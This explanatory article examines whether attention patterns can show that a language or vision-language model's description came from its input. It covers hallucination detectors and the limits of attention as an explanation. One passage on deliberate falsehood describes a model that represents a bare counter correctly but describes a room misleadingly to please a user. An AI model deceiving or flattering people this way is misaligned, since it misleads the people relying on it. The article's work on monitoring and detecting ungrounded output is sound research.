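# Can attention patterns verify that a model's description matches what it processed?

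## What is being checked, and what are attention patterns?

Large language models write text one small piece at a time. Vision-language models (VLMs) do the same with an image as part of their input. Both are transformers, a type of neural network whose central operation is attention. Attention lets the computation at one position in a text draw on other positions, and each of these links has a weight between 0 and 1. Anyone who can run the model can record the weights, so researchers have tried to use them to check what the model writes. If a model describes a photograph or summarises a contract, the weights might show whether it drew on that input at all. Most of the experiments use open models of roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot read the internals of the leading commercial systems.

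Suppose a VLM receives a photograph of a kitchen with a stove, a sink and a bare counter, and writes, "A tidy kitchen with a stove, a sink and a microwave." The microwave is a typical hallucination (content that the input does not support). *ReactBench* (2026), a benchmark of doctored images, includes cases where editors had removed an object from the picture, but its usual surroundings were enough to make a model report it.

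Does the model's description match what it processed? That sounds like one question, but it runs together three, about truth, origin and agreement.

### Truth, origin and agreement

Truth is the simplest. Is there a microwave in the photograph? Anyone holding the photograph can settle that without opening the model.

Origin concerns whether the model produced the description from this photograph or would have written the same thing about any kitchen. A true description can still fail here. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction for systems that retrieve documents and cite them. When asked for the capital of Germany, such a system may produce "Berlin" from its training, then cite a retrieved page that happens to contain the same fact. The page supports the answer but played no part in producing it. Under the paper's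 definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the citation moved to the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims (14%), although the passage that supported the claim was still there. On a set of web passages, it moved for only 2.9% of claims. The test doesn't show where the answers came from, but it does show that some citations follow word overlap, which makes those citations poor evidence of an answer's source.

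In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, and didn't tell the models that the images were missing. The models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. A right answer on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model used the picture, although the result doesn't prove that a model ignores a picture when it has one.

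Checking agreement means comparing the description with the model's internal state to see whether the text fits what the model took the photograph to show. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) make the corresponding distinction for text. They call a model accurate when its belief fits the facts and honest when its statement fits its belief, where "belief" means the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. A model can therefore have either property without the other. For images, researchers usually look for the model's interpretation in its hidden states, the vectors it holds for each token at each layer. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained on those vectors.

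The kitchen can illustrate each combination.

| Case | In the kitchen | True of the input? | Produced from the input? | Agrees with the internal reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | A microwave is there, and the model names it from the photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky guess | A microwave is there, but the model would have named one in any kitchen | Yes | No | Either |
| Ungrounded invention | No microwave; the words "kitchen" and "stove" suggest one | No | No | Often not |
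| Misperception | No microwave; the model encodes a bread bin as one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberate falsehood | No microwave; the model represents the bare counter correctly but names one to please a client | No | Not the false part | No |

A grounded description, in the sense that matters for checking, needs a yes on both truth and origin. Only the correct reading qualifies.

A monitor that checks only what a description was based on cannot detect misperception. When a model misperceives a photograph, it still uses the photograph, and its text matches its internal state. Even a perfect record of what the model used would therefore not reveal that the description is false.

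Ungrounded invention and deliberate falsehood can have the same three answers, which makes it hard to catch lies by comparing text with internal states. A mismatch between the two doesn't establish deception, because plain errors often show the same mismatch. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two open 7-billion-parameter VLMs about the colour, material or shape of objects. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to test whether the image's hidden states contained the correct answer. They estimate that it was there for 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. In most such cases, then, a model that writes "green" about a red traffic light has encoded the red. *NoLan* (2026) reports a similar result for whether an object is present at all. On the samples where the older LLaVA-1.5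 hallucinated, its image encoder, tested alone, could still judge whether the object was present with 83% accuracy.

Being able to read some content out of a hidden state with a probe also does not show that the model used that content, a limitation that Hong and Quan (2026) state about their own probes in *To See or To Please*. "What the model took the input to be" is therefore less definite than the table suggests.

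A lie and an invention differ, then, in why the correct content is missing from the description. For Ren and colleagues, a lie requires an intention that the receiver believe the false statement. *Debate with Images*, by Fang, Hou and colleagues, gives an example in which a user who cares about space asks for a description of a kitchen. The model notes that a wide-angle lens makes the room look larger, then answers that the room is very spacious. Most cases are less explicit. A practical test could be to ask the model for a plain list of the appliances, then for a sales listing, and see whether the microwave appears only in the sales listing.

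### How a transformer produces a word

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented as a vector. In a VLM, an image encoder turns the photograph into more vectors, called image tokens, which join the text tokens in one sequence. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens, and MiniGPT-4, another open VLM, uses 32 (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*).

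When the model is about to write the word after "a sink and a", its input sequence contains a start token, the image tokens, the user's instruction and everything the model has written so far. The model predicts one token at a time and appends each to the sequence, so "stove", once written, is input for every later word. "Microwave" could therefore come from the photograph or from the model's own sentence about a kitchen with a stove. The second source works through the language prior, which is the model's tendency to predict certain words from text alone.

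The vectors pass through a series of layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5). In each layer, attention first moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The attention step goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. An attention head, one of several units working side by side in a layer, computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the current position is looking for, the key for what a token offers as a match, and the value for the information that the token will pass on. With q as the query of the current position, kⱼ as the key of token j and d as the length of these vectors, the attention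 weight on token j is

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

The sum in the denominator runs over only the current token and earlier ones, because a mask hides later positions. This function, the softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a head with d = 64, the size in the original transformer, can attend to only three tokens: an image token for the patch of bare counter, the instruction word "describe", and the model's earlier word "stove". If the dot products of the query with their keys are 16, 0 and 8, dividing by √64 = 8 gives 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials of these are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67 for the counter, 0.09 for "describe" and 0.24 for "stove".

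If the dot product for "stove" increases from 8 to 24 and the others stay the same, the weight on "stove" rises to 0.71 and the weight on the counter falls to 0.26, even though the query matches the counter as well as before. Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so a low weight on the image may mean that the image matched poorly, or only that something else matched better.

Every head in every layer has its own set of such weights, and "attention pattern" refers to the whole collection. Researchers summarize it by adding up the weights for each type of token. Jiang and colleagues define a head's visual attention ratio as the sum of its weights on all image tokens when the model writes a given word. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) splits the total into four shares, for the start token, the image, the instruction and the model's earlier output, which again add up to 1.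 For the microwave, one would decide which layers and heads to count, then compare the image's share with that of the earlier output.

### Why attention is a tempting monitor

The weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, because the model already computes them as it writes. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tried a more direct test of origin, in which they replaced the photograph with other images and measured how much the prediction for the next word changed. They used one substitute image for each class of object in the dataset. COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, has 80 such classes, so the test needs 80 extra runs of the model, while the attention score needs none.

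Attention weights also point to particular inputs. A confidence score can flag "microwave" as doubtful, but attention weights can lead a reviewer to the patch of counter or the word "stove". Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues add that, because the feed-forward networks process each position separately, attention is the only way information can pass between tokens in a single run. They are right about the architecture, but the size of a weight does not necessarily measure how much information passed. If a head puts a weight of 0.67 on a token whose value vector is close to zero, very little information passes. This is one reason researchers dispute whether attention weights faithfully show what a model used.

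The method needs neither a reference list of what the kitchen contains nor a second model to act as judge. Requiring either would make the method pointless in most real uses. Researchers do need labelled examples to find out whether it works. But *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the detector may be relying on the same signals that produced the hallucination.

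### How researchers score a detector

A detector of this kind scores each object word, with higher scores for words that look more like hallucinations. A user then picks a threshold and flags every word that scores above it. Since the best threshold depends on the use, researchers mostly report two measures that cover all thresholds.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated word above a random real one. Guessing gives 50%. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the detector's average precision, the proportion of flagged words that are hallucinated. Here guessing gives the base rate, the proportion of positive cases in the data (here, hallucinated words), so the value varies between datasets, as Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the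 ROC Plot*.

Suppose a detector ranks ten object words, two of them hallucinated, and places the hallucinated ones second and fourth. There are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one hallucinated and one real word. The hallucinated word in second place ranks above seven of the eight real words and the one in fourth place ranks above six, so AUROC is 13/16, or 81%. AUPRC is the average of the precision at each hallucinated word. That precision is one of the top two, then two of the top four, so AUPRC is 50%.

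If we replace each real word with ten real words, keeping the order the same, AUROC stays at 81%. But the hallucinated words drop to places 11 and 22, where precision is 1/11 and 2/22, so AUPRC falls to 9%. A reviewer working down this list would meet ten false alarms before the first hallucination, and the AUROC would not show this.

Published results show the same gap in milder form. Chen and colleagues tested a detector on Gemma-4-E4B, a small open VLM, using the model's attention to the image. The AUROC was 76.2%, which looks respectable, but the AUPRC was 33.7%, against 15.1% for guessing. At a typical threshold, most of the flagged objects would really be in the picture.

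Average precision also depends on which class counts as positive. Jiang and colleagues report up to 88% for attention to the image on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but their positive class was real objects, which made up 4,397 of their 6,239 object words. Guessing would have scored about 70%. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of measure on the same model, with hallucinated objects as the positive class, and got 51.9%, where guessing would have scored 25.1%.

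## Do attention weights show what a model actually used?

A detector that scores "microwave" by the image's share of attention is based on the assumption that a larger share means the model relied more on the image. Researchers tested that assumption in 2019 on models much simpler than today's VLMs.

The standard in this debate is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation shows what caused the output, as opposed to looking plausible. A heat map that highlights the counter when the model writes "microwave" looks plausible, but it is faithful only if the counter influenced the choice of that word. For Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, an explanation can count as faithful even when the answer it explains is wrong, so the dispute is only about what caused the answer.

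### The 2019 experiments

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that classify texts, answer questions about them or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, so the hidden state for each word can carry information from all the others. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, with one weight per word, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The weights are easy to show as a heat map over the text.

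Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which shows how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the word's input, and the change in output when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on some newsgroup posts to 0.47 on some hospital discharge summaries, and was 0.37 on film reviews. Using a simpler encoder that processes each word separately raised the figure for film reviews to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace concede that neither measure is a ground truth, and unimportant words may add noise to the rankings. But the two measures generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

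They then changed only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling them often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on the word "waste", but an alternative set concentrated on "was" gave the same prediction. The exception was patients whom the model classed as diabetic. For them, moving attention away from a few words did change the output, probably because those words were strong evidence for the diagnosis.

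Serrano and Smith removed an item from the attention layer by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1, then ran the final layer again. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect what the model used. But in the models that weighted whole sentences, for 84–90% of test documents, neither removal changed the predicted class.

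Serrano and Smith next removed items in order of importance until the prediction changed. If attention identified what the decision was based on, removing the items with the highest attention weights first should have changed the prediction quickly. Removing items in order of gradient often took fewer removals. For every model with an encoder that mixes information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

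### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights by hand, one text at a time, after the rest of the network had learned to work with the original weights. Their result therefore doesn't show that any trained model would produce the altered weights. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. A two-class classifier reduces a film review of about 179 words to one number, and many different weightings can yield the same number.

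Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first gave every word equal weight. On a set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases found, only from 0.964 to 0.960. A task that a model can do without attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything, so they dropped the two news datasets. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the starting point alone changes the weights. The weights stayed much the same for short review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those patients less impressive.

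In another test, they took the attention weights from a trained model and imposed them on a simple network that sees each word in isolation. Arbitrary weights should not help this network. The table gives the resulting F1 scores.

| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
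| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat both equal weights and the network's own on all four datasets, so they do hold information about which words matter.

The last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. These alternative weights were mostly poor guides for the simple network, but the models that produced them could still predict well. On film reviews, one model reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 out of a possible 0.693. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should give pause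 to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

That concession matters more than the rest of the reply for checking a description, because such a check requires faithfulness. Two models with nearly the same predictions can show different attention, even when neither was trained to mislead an observer.

### For or against the output

An input can matter a great deal by counting against the model's output, but attention weights don't show this because they are never negative. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant review that praises the service and calls the food garbage. The model classes the review as negative. The praise counts against that result, but a heat map of the attention weights shows it in the same colour as the insult.

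Their test takes the input with the largest weight, removes it, and computes

ΔC = confidence in the original answer with the input − confidence without it

Liu and colleagues count a violation when ΔC is negative, meaning the model was more confident without the input that supposedly explained its answer. For raw attention weights, they found violations in 31% of cases on restaurant and business reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Using only the sign of the gradient reduced them to 16%, 18% and 27%. Because removing an input can confuse a model in ways unrelated to the input's content, Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing it.

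Suppose the patch of bare counter in the kitchen photograph has the largest weight when the model writes "microwave". The model may have mistaken something on the counter for a microwave. Or the patch may have lowered the probability of "microwave", and the model wrote the word anyway because of its language prior. The weight is the same in both cases, so a reviewer can't use it to tell which happened. The gradient could help distinguish them, but computing it takes a backward pass, which gives up part of attention's computational advantage.

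### What carries over to transformers

The 2019 results come from models with one attention layer on top of an encoder, usually a recurrent one. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the debate rested largely on encoder models that classify text rather than generate it. The correlations and percentages from 2019 are therefore weak evidence about a current VLM. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention might behave differently. They also thought their removal test was too coarse for text generation, where almost any change can alter the output.

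The insensitivity to shuffled attention weights that Jain and Wallace found came partly from the recurrent encoder and isn't a property of attention in general. If the hidden states for all words are nearly alike, any weighted average of them is nearly the same, so shuffling the weights changes little. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) tested two modified recurrent encoders and found that shuffling the weights changed the output significantly.

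A transformer has no recurrent network carrying information around its attention layers, which should make attention more informative. But it also has far more attention to interpret. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open language model, has 28 layers of 24 heads, so it produces 672 sets of weights for every word, and these may not agree. The test by Liu and colleagues included two transformers that answer questions about images, VisualBERT and LXMERT, and raw attention in LXMERT had violations in about 40% of cases. Both are older models that pick an answer from a fixed list, but the result shows that the problem of direction can occur without recurrence.

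### Why a weight is not a contribution

Four features of the transformer make the attention weight on a token differ from what the token contributes to the output: the size of the value vectors, the mixing of information between layers, attention sinks, and what later layers do with the result.

**Value vectors differ in size.** Because a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure a token's contribution by the length of the weighted vector,

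contribution of token j = aⱼ × ‖f(xⱼ)‖

where aⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the token's value vector after the head's output transformation. Take a head that gives an image token a weight of 0.8 and a text token a weight of 0.2. If the image token's vector has length 0.1 and the text token's has length 2, the contributions are

- image token: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- text token: 0.2 × 2 = 0.40

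The head puts four times as much weight on the image as on the text, but the text contributes five times as much as the image to the head's output. A monitor that reads only the weights would report that the head drew mainly on the image.

Kobayashi and colleagues compared attention weights with the lengths of the vectors they multiply in BERT, an early transformer, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the vector lengths typically stayed within about 22% of their mean, so the weight is a fair guide to most tokens' contributions within a head. The large gaps between weight and contribution were at special tokens and punctuation. For the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, meaning that higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors.

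Even the corrected measure, attention weight multiplied by vector length, has no sign. A long vector may push towards "microwave", away from it, or in a direction that makes no difference to that word. Among the attention-based methods Liu and colleagues tested, this measure and raw attention had the most violations.

**Layers mix information.** After the first layer, the vector at the position of "stove" no longer represents only that word, because attention has added information from earlier positions, including the image. Suppose a later layer puts 0.1 of its weight on image tokens and 0.9 on "stove", and in an earlier layer the position of "stove" had put 0.5 on image tokens. If information flowed strictly in proportion to the weights, the image would account for 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 of what the later layer receives, even though the direct weight on image tokens is only 0.1.

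Mixing also means that the region a heat map highlights may not be the source of the information the model used. Most image encoders exchange information between patches before the language model receives them, so the image token for the counter may carry information about the stove or the whole room.

The 2019 experiments give good evidence that mixing matters. When Serrano and Smith limited each word's context to its near neighbours, it took far fewer removals to change the prediction. With no mixing, attention generally ranked items at least as well as gradients did. Jain and Wallace found higher correlations with a word-by-word encoder, which fits the same explanation.

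**Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive much attention but contribute little information.** A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no input is useful to it. In language models, much of the spare weight goes to tokens with little meaning, such as the start token, a full stop or BERT's separator token.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that image tokens can be sinks too. VLMs such as LLaVA-1.5 give certain image tokens high weights whatever the current word is. For example, the same irrelevant patches stood out for "knife" and "cup". The hidden states of these tokens had extreme values in the same few dimensions as the start token's, which suggests that VLMs inherit the behaviour from their language models. Performance hardly changed when the researchers blocked attention to these sinks, but it dropped significantly when they blocked the same number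 of random image tokens.

One possible correction is to ignore the sinks and read the rest of the map. Kang and colleagues do something like this when they look for heads that focus on the image. They discard heads with less than 0.2 of their weight on image tokens, then compute the share of the remaining heads' image attention that falls outside the sinks. A head with 0.6 of its weight on the image, including 0.45 on sinks, has a share of 0.25. Blocking image attention in the heads with high shares hurt LLaVA-1.5 more than blocking it in random heads, so the correction finds heads that matter.

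Later work shows that an uncorrected total can mislead badly. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), removing an image sink sent its attention to the sink in the text rather than to the object in question, and the answers stayed nearly the same. The image's share of attention can therefore fall sharply with almost no change in the model's answers. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the tokens that become sinks in the language model are nearly identical from one image to the next, even before its first layer, so attention to them can hardly reflect what is in a particular photograph.

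The choice of layer also matters. *SAGE* (2026) reports that attention in early and late layers tends to fall on the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in middle layers changes with the prompt. Averaging over all layers mixes the two patterns.

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025), however, found that sinks that arise earlier, in the image encoder, carry coarse information about the scene. In a picture of a kitchen, that information might lead a model to expect a microwave. A detector that drops every sink without checking where it arose could lose this information.

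**Later layers can override what a head read.** Each layer adds its output to the running vector at a position, and a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added. A head in the middle of the model might correctly pass on that the counter is bare, but a later feed-forward network might still raise the probability of "microwave" because kitchens usually have one. The head's attention weights would be the same whether or not this happened.

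There is less direct evidence for this step than for the others. Liu and colleagues found that violations became more common as they added layers to recurrent and convolutional models, which fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others. Veikherman and colleagues found the correct colours encoded even when the model answered wrongly. This shows that available information can fail to determine the answer, but not at which layer it was lost.

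### What follows from a missing path

Attention weights support one secure conclusion, which is that an output word cannot depend on an input if masks block every path between them. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between token positions, so when a mask sets a weight to exactly 0, no information passes along that link in that head. The input could still affect the word through other heads or through other positions in earlier layers, so those paths must be blocked too.

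This is a proof, but its conditions are strict. Softmax weights are never 0, so in an ordinary run every earlier token has a path to the current word, and only a mask can close that path. A weight of 0.001 leaves it open, and many small weights across hundreds of heads can add up.

Blocking the direct links isn't enough either, because information about the photograph can still reach a word indirectly. If the word after "a sink and a" can attend to the instruction, and the instruction's tokens came after the photograph and attended to it, those tokens can pass the information on. The model's own earlier words can too. If the model wrote "stove" because the photograph showed one, that word carries information about the photograph even after someone blocks all attention to the image tokens. To exclude the photograph completely, one would have to block it from the first generated word onwards.

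An open attention path shows only that the input could have affected the output. A head may have put its weight on an attention sink, or a later layer may have cancelled what the head passed on. Attention weights recorded during an ordinary run therefore can't prove either that the model used the photograph or that it ignored it. Stronger conclusions require an intervention, such as a knockout experiment, in which researchers block chosen attention links in a vision-language model and see how the output changes.

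### Learning which heads matter

Repeating interventions for every description takes a lot of compute. The best reply to the critics of attention uses interventions once, to learn how to read the weights. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) first observe that different heads attend to different things. They asked a small language model for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head attended to the three distances that the model mentioned in its answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over all heads makes the useful head's pattern hard to see.

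Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient. For a source s, which may be a word or a sentence in the supplied text, the score is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to the source, averaged over the words of the answer, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 examples and, 32 times for each, hide a random half or so of the input from the model with an attention mask. They record how probable the original answer still is. The coefficients are then adjusted until the summed scores of the visible sources track that probability as closely as possible. Training costs about as much as 64,000 runs of the model, but after that a new answer needs no further removals.

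They tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with tasks that included summarising news and answering questions from documents. They measured how far the probability of the answer fell after they removed the five sources with the highest scores, and whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat gradients and plain averages of attention on both measures. It performed about as well as methods that remove text many times for each new answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

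Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that raw attention weights mostly don't agree with the effect of leaving words out. Cohen-Wang and colleagues answer a good part of this criticism by showing that weights from many heads, combined using a coefficient for each head, can predict such effects in modern transformers. The coefficient can be near zero for a head that mostly attends to a sink and large for a head whose output matters.

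Each coefficient applies to a whole head, so it can't correct for a single token with an unusually short value vector or make the same head count for one sentence and against another. The scores are also additive, so they miss interactions between sources. If a contract states a fee on two pages, removing either page may change nothing while removing both changes the answer, and no sum of separate scores can represent that. Another limit, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, is that attention helps form the probabilities for all candidate words, not just the one the model picks. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both.

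For checking descriptions, the method's most important limit is its training objective, which rewards a high correlation between scores and effects within each example. Because correlation ignores overall scale, the method learns which sentences mattered more than others for a given answer, but it doesn't directly learn how much the supplied text mattered in total. That total is needed to distinguish an answer based on the text from one the model would have given anyway.

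## Can attention tell whether an answer comes from the supplied text?

Some hallucination detectors compare a model's attention to the supplied text with its attention to its own earlier words, so they seem to come closer than AT2 to measuring how much the supplied text mattered in total. They find errors better than chance, but it is much less clear whether they can tell that an answer didn't come from the text, mainly because of how researchers label the examples.

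### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied contextual hallucinations, where the supplied text contains the right facts but the model writes something the text doesn't support. They suspected that this happens more when a model attends to its own output instead of the text. For a head that has N prompt tokens and n generated tokens to attend to, they compute

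prompt average = (total weight on the prompt) / N

output average = (total weight on the generated tokens) / n

lookback ratio = prompt average / (prompt average + output average)

Suppose 100 prompt tokens share 0.6 of a head's attention and ten generated tokens share 0.4. The average attention per token is 0.006 for the prompt and 0.04 for the generated text, so the ratio is 0.006 / 0.046, or about 0.13. The ratio is low even though the prompt gets most of the attention, because the prompt is ten times as long. A head that spread its attention evenly over all tokens would have a ratio of 0.5 at any length.

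Other heads' ratios change as the answer grows. If the same head still splits its attention 0.6 to 0.4 after 50 generated tokens, the average attention per generated token falls to 0.008 and the ratio rises to 0.43. A head that always attends to the start token and the previous word would behave like this, so the ratio can indicate how far into the answer a word is.

LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, has 1,024 attention heads, so each word has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each ratio over the words of a passage, multiply each average by a learned coefficient and add the results. A logistic function turns the sum into a probability that the passage is correct. Unlike AT2, Lookback Lens learns its coefficients from labels that mark statements as supported or hallucinated.

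### What Lookback Lens achieved

Chuang and colleagues had the model summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions. Each question came with three documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o marked the unsupported phrases. It labelled 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers as correct, and people agreed with 97% of its labels on a sample of 70 summaries.

The table gives AUROC for Lookback Lens and for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states at layer 28. "Marked spans" are the stretches of text that GPT-4o's marking produced. A live monitor has no such marks, so Chuang and colleagues also tested windows of eight tokens, counting a window as hallucinated if it overlapped any marked phrase.

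| Detector | Answers only | Summaries only | Trained on answers, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, marked spans | 91.2% | 88.8% | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| Hidden states, marked spans | 91.4% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| Lookback Lens, windows | 87.1% | 85.3% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Hidden states, windows | 97.3% | 95.2% | 57.7% | 58.8% |

Lookback Lens and hidden states perform about equally well on marked spans. Both beat a published entailment model, which judges whether a document supports a statement. That model scored 76.6% on summaries and 58.6% on answers. With windows, Lookback Lens transfers to a new task better than hidden states do, but its score of 66% is weak for a monitor.

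The learned coefficients differ in sign because more attention to the prompt goes with correct statements in some heads and with hallucinated ones in others. Chuang and colleagues guess that the second kind of head keeps an answer consistent with itself. Using the 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign gave 81–83% across tasks, while using 100 heads of only one sign gave 73–75%. Because heads differ in this way, a reviewer can't treat a low lookback ratio as evidence of hallucination without knowing which head it came from.

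### Which heads carry the signal

Later work found a useful signal in very few heads. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2026), Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues give an example in which Llama-3.1-8B mentions a falcon when saying what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, though the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 attends strongly to the previous token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where this attention drops sharply. Most other heads in the layer give that token little weight throughout. When Vazhentsev and colleagues averaged all the heads in a layer, the difference between correct and incorrect answers largely disappeared.

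Their method, RAUQ, needs no labelled examples. In each layer, it picks the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token. It then gives each word a confidence

cᵢ = α × pᵢ + (1 − α) × aᵢ × cᵢ₋₁

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word, aᵢ is the chosen head's attention to the preceding token, and α sets the balance between them. The last factor carries doubt forward, so a word that depends on a shaky predecessor also scores lower. RAUQ averages the logarithms of these confidences over the answer and takes the most doubtful result among the middle layers.

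RAUQ adds less than 1% to the running time. Across four base models of 7 to 10 billion parameters, its mean AUROC was 71.6%, compared with 71.0% for perplexity, which uses only the word probabilities. The gap was wider on the paper's main metric, the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve when a user discards the most doubtful ones. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ averaged 0.413 and perplexity 0.370.

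Attention alone did much worse. Vazhentsev and colleagues took an older score built from attention weights, which averaged 0.069 on the same measure. Leaving out attention to the prompt raised the average to 0.101, which is awkward for anyone hoping to trace an answer to its source. Selecting heads raised it to 0.144.

Heads also differ between models. Chuang and colleagues transferred their detector from LLaMA-2-7B to the 13-billion-parameter version by fitting a linear map between the two models' heads. On marked spans in question answering, the transferred detector had an AUROC of 80.6%, compared with 93.3% for a detector trained on the larger model.

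Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) show in *LEMON* why simply reusing the coefficients fails. They gave Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B the same data about a restaurant that closes on Mondays, and both models wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. Both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so one can compare their lookback ratios for the false "Sunday" head by head, and the correlation was 0.04. At layer 30, head 13, the ratio was near its maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. Across 104 hallucinated words shared by the two models, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

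The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with the matching parts of the layer's output matrix, doesn't change the function the layer computes. So there is no reason to expect similar heads to be in the same places in two separately trained models.

### A monitor for unseen models

LEMON deals with this by treating every head alike. It works in five steps:

1. It discards attention weights below 0.1.
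2. It merges the prompt into one node and each run of eight generated tokens into another.
3. It links the nodes by the remaining attention, keeping a separate value for each layer and head, and gives each node the average probability of its words.
4. A small neural network passes information along the links, applying the same operation to every head in every layer.
5. It averages the results over all heads and layers and turns the average into a score for each run of eight tokens.

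Renumbering the heads leaves the score unchanged. Averaging over heads destroyed the signal in the RAUQ experiments, but LEMON averages only after the network has processed each head's attention separately. A second version, which also mixes information between heads and layers, did slightly worse on hallucinations.

LEMON's threshold could make it miss some heads' use of the supplied text entirely. If a head spreads 0.6 of its attention evenly over 100 prompt tokens, each token gets only 0.006, which can fall below the threshold.

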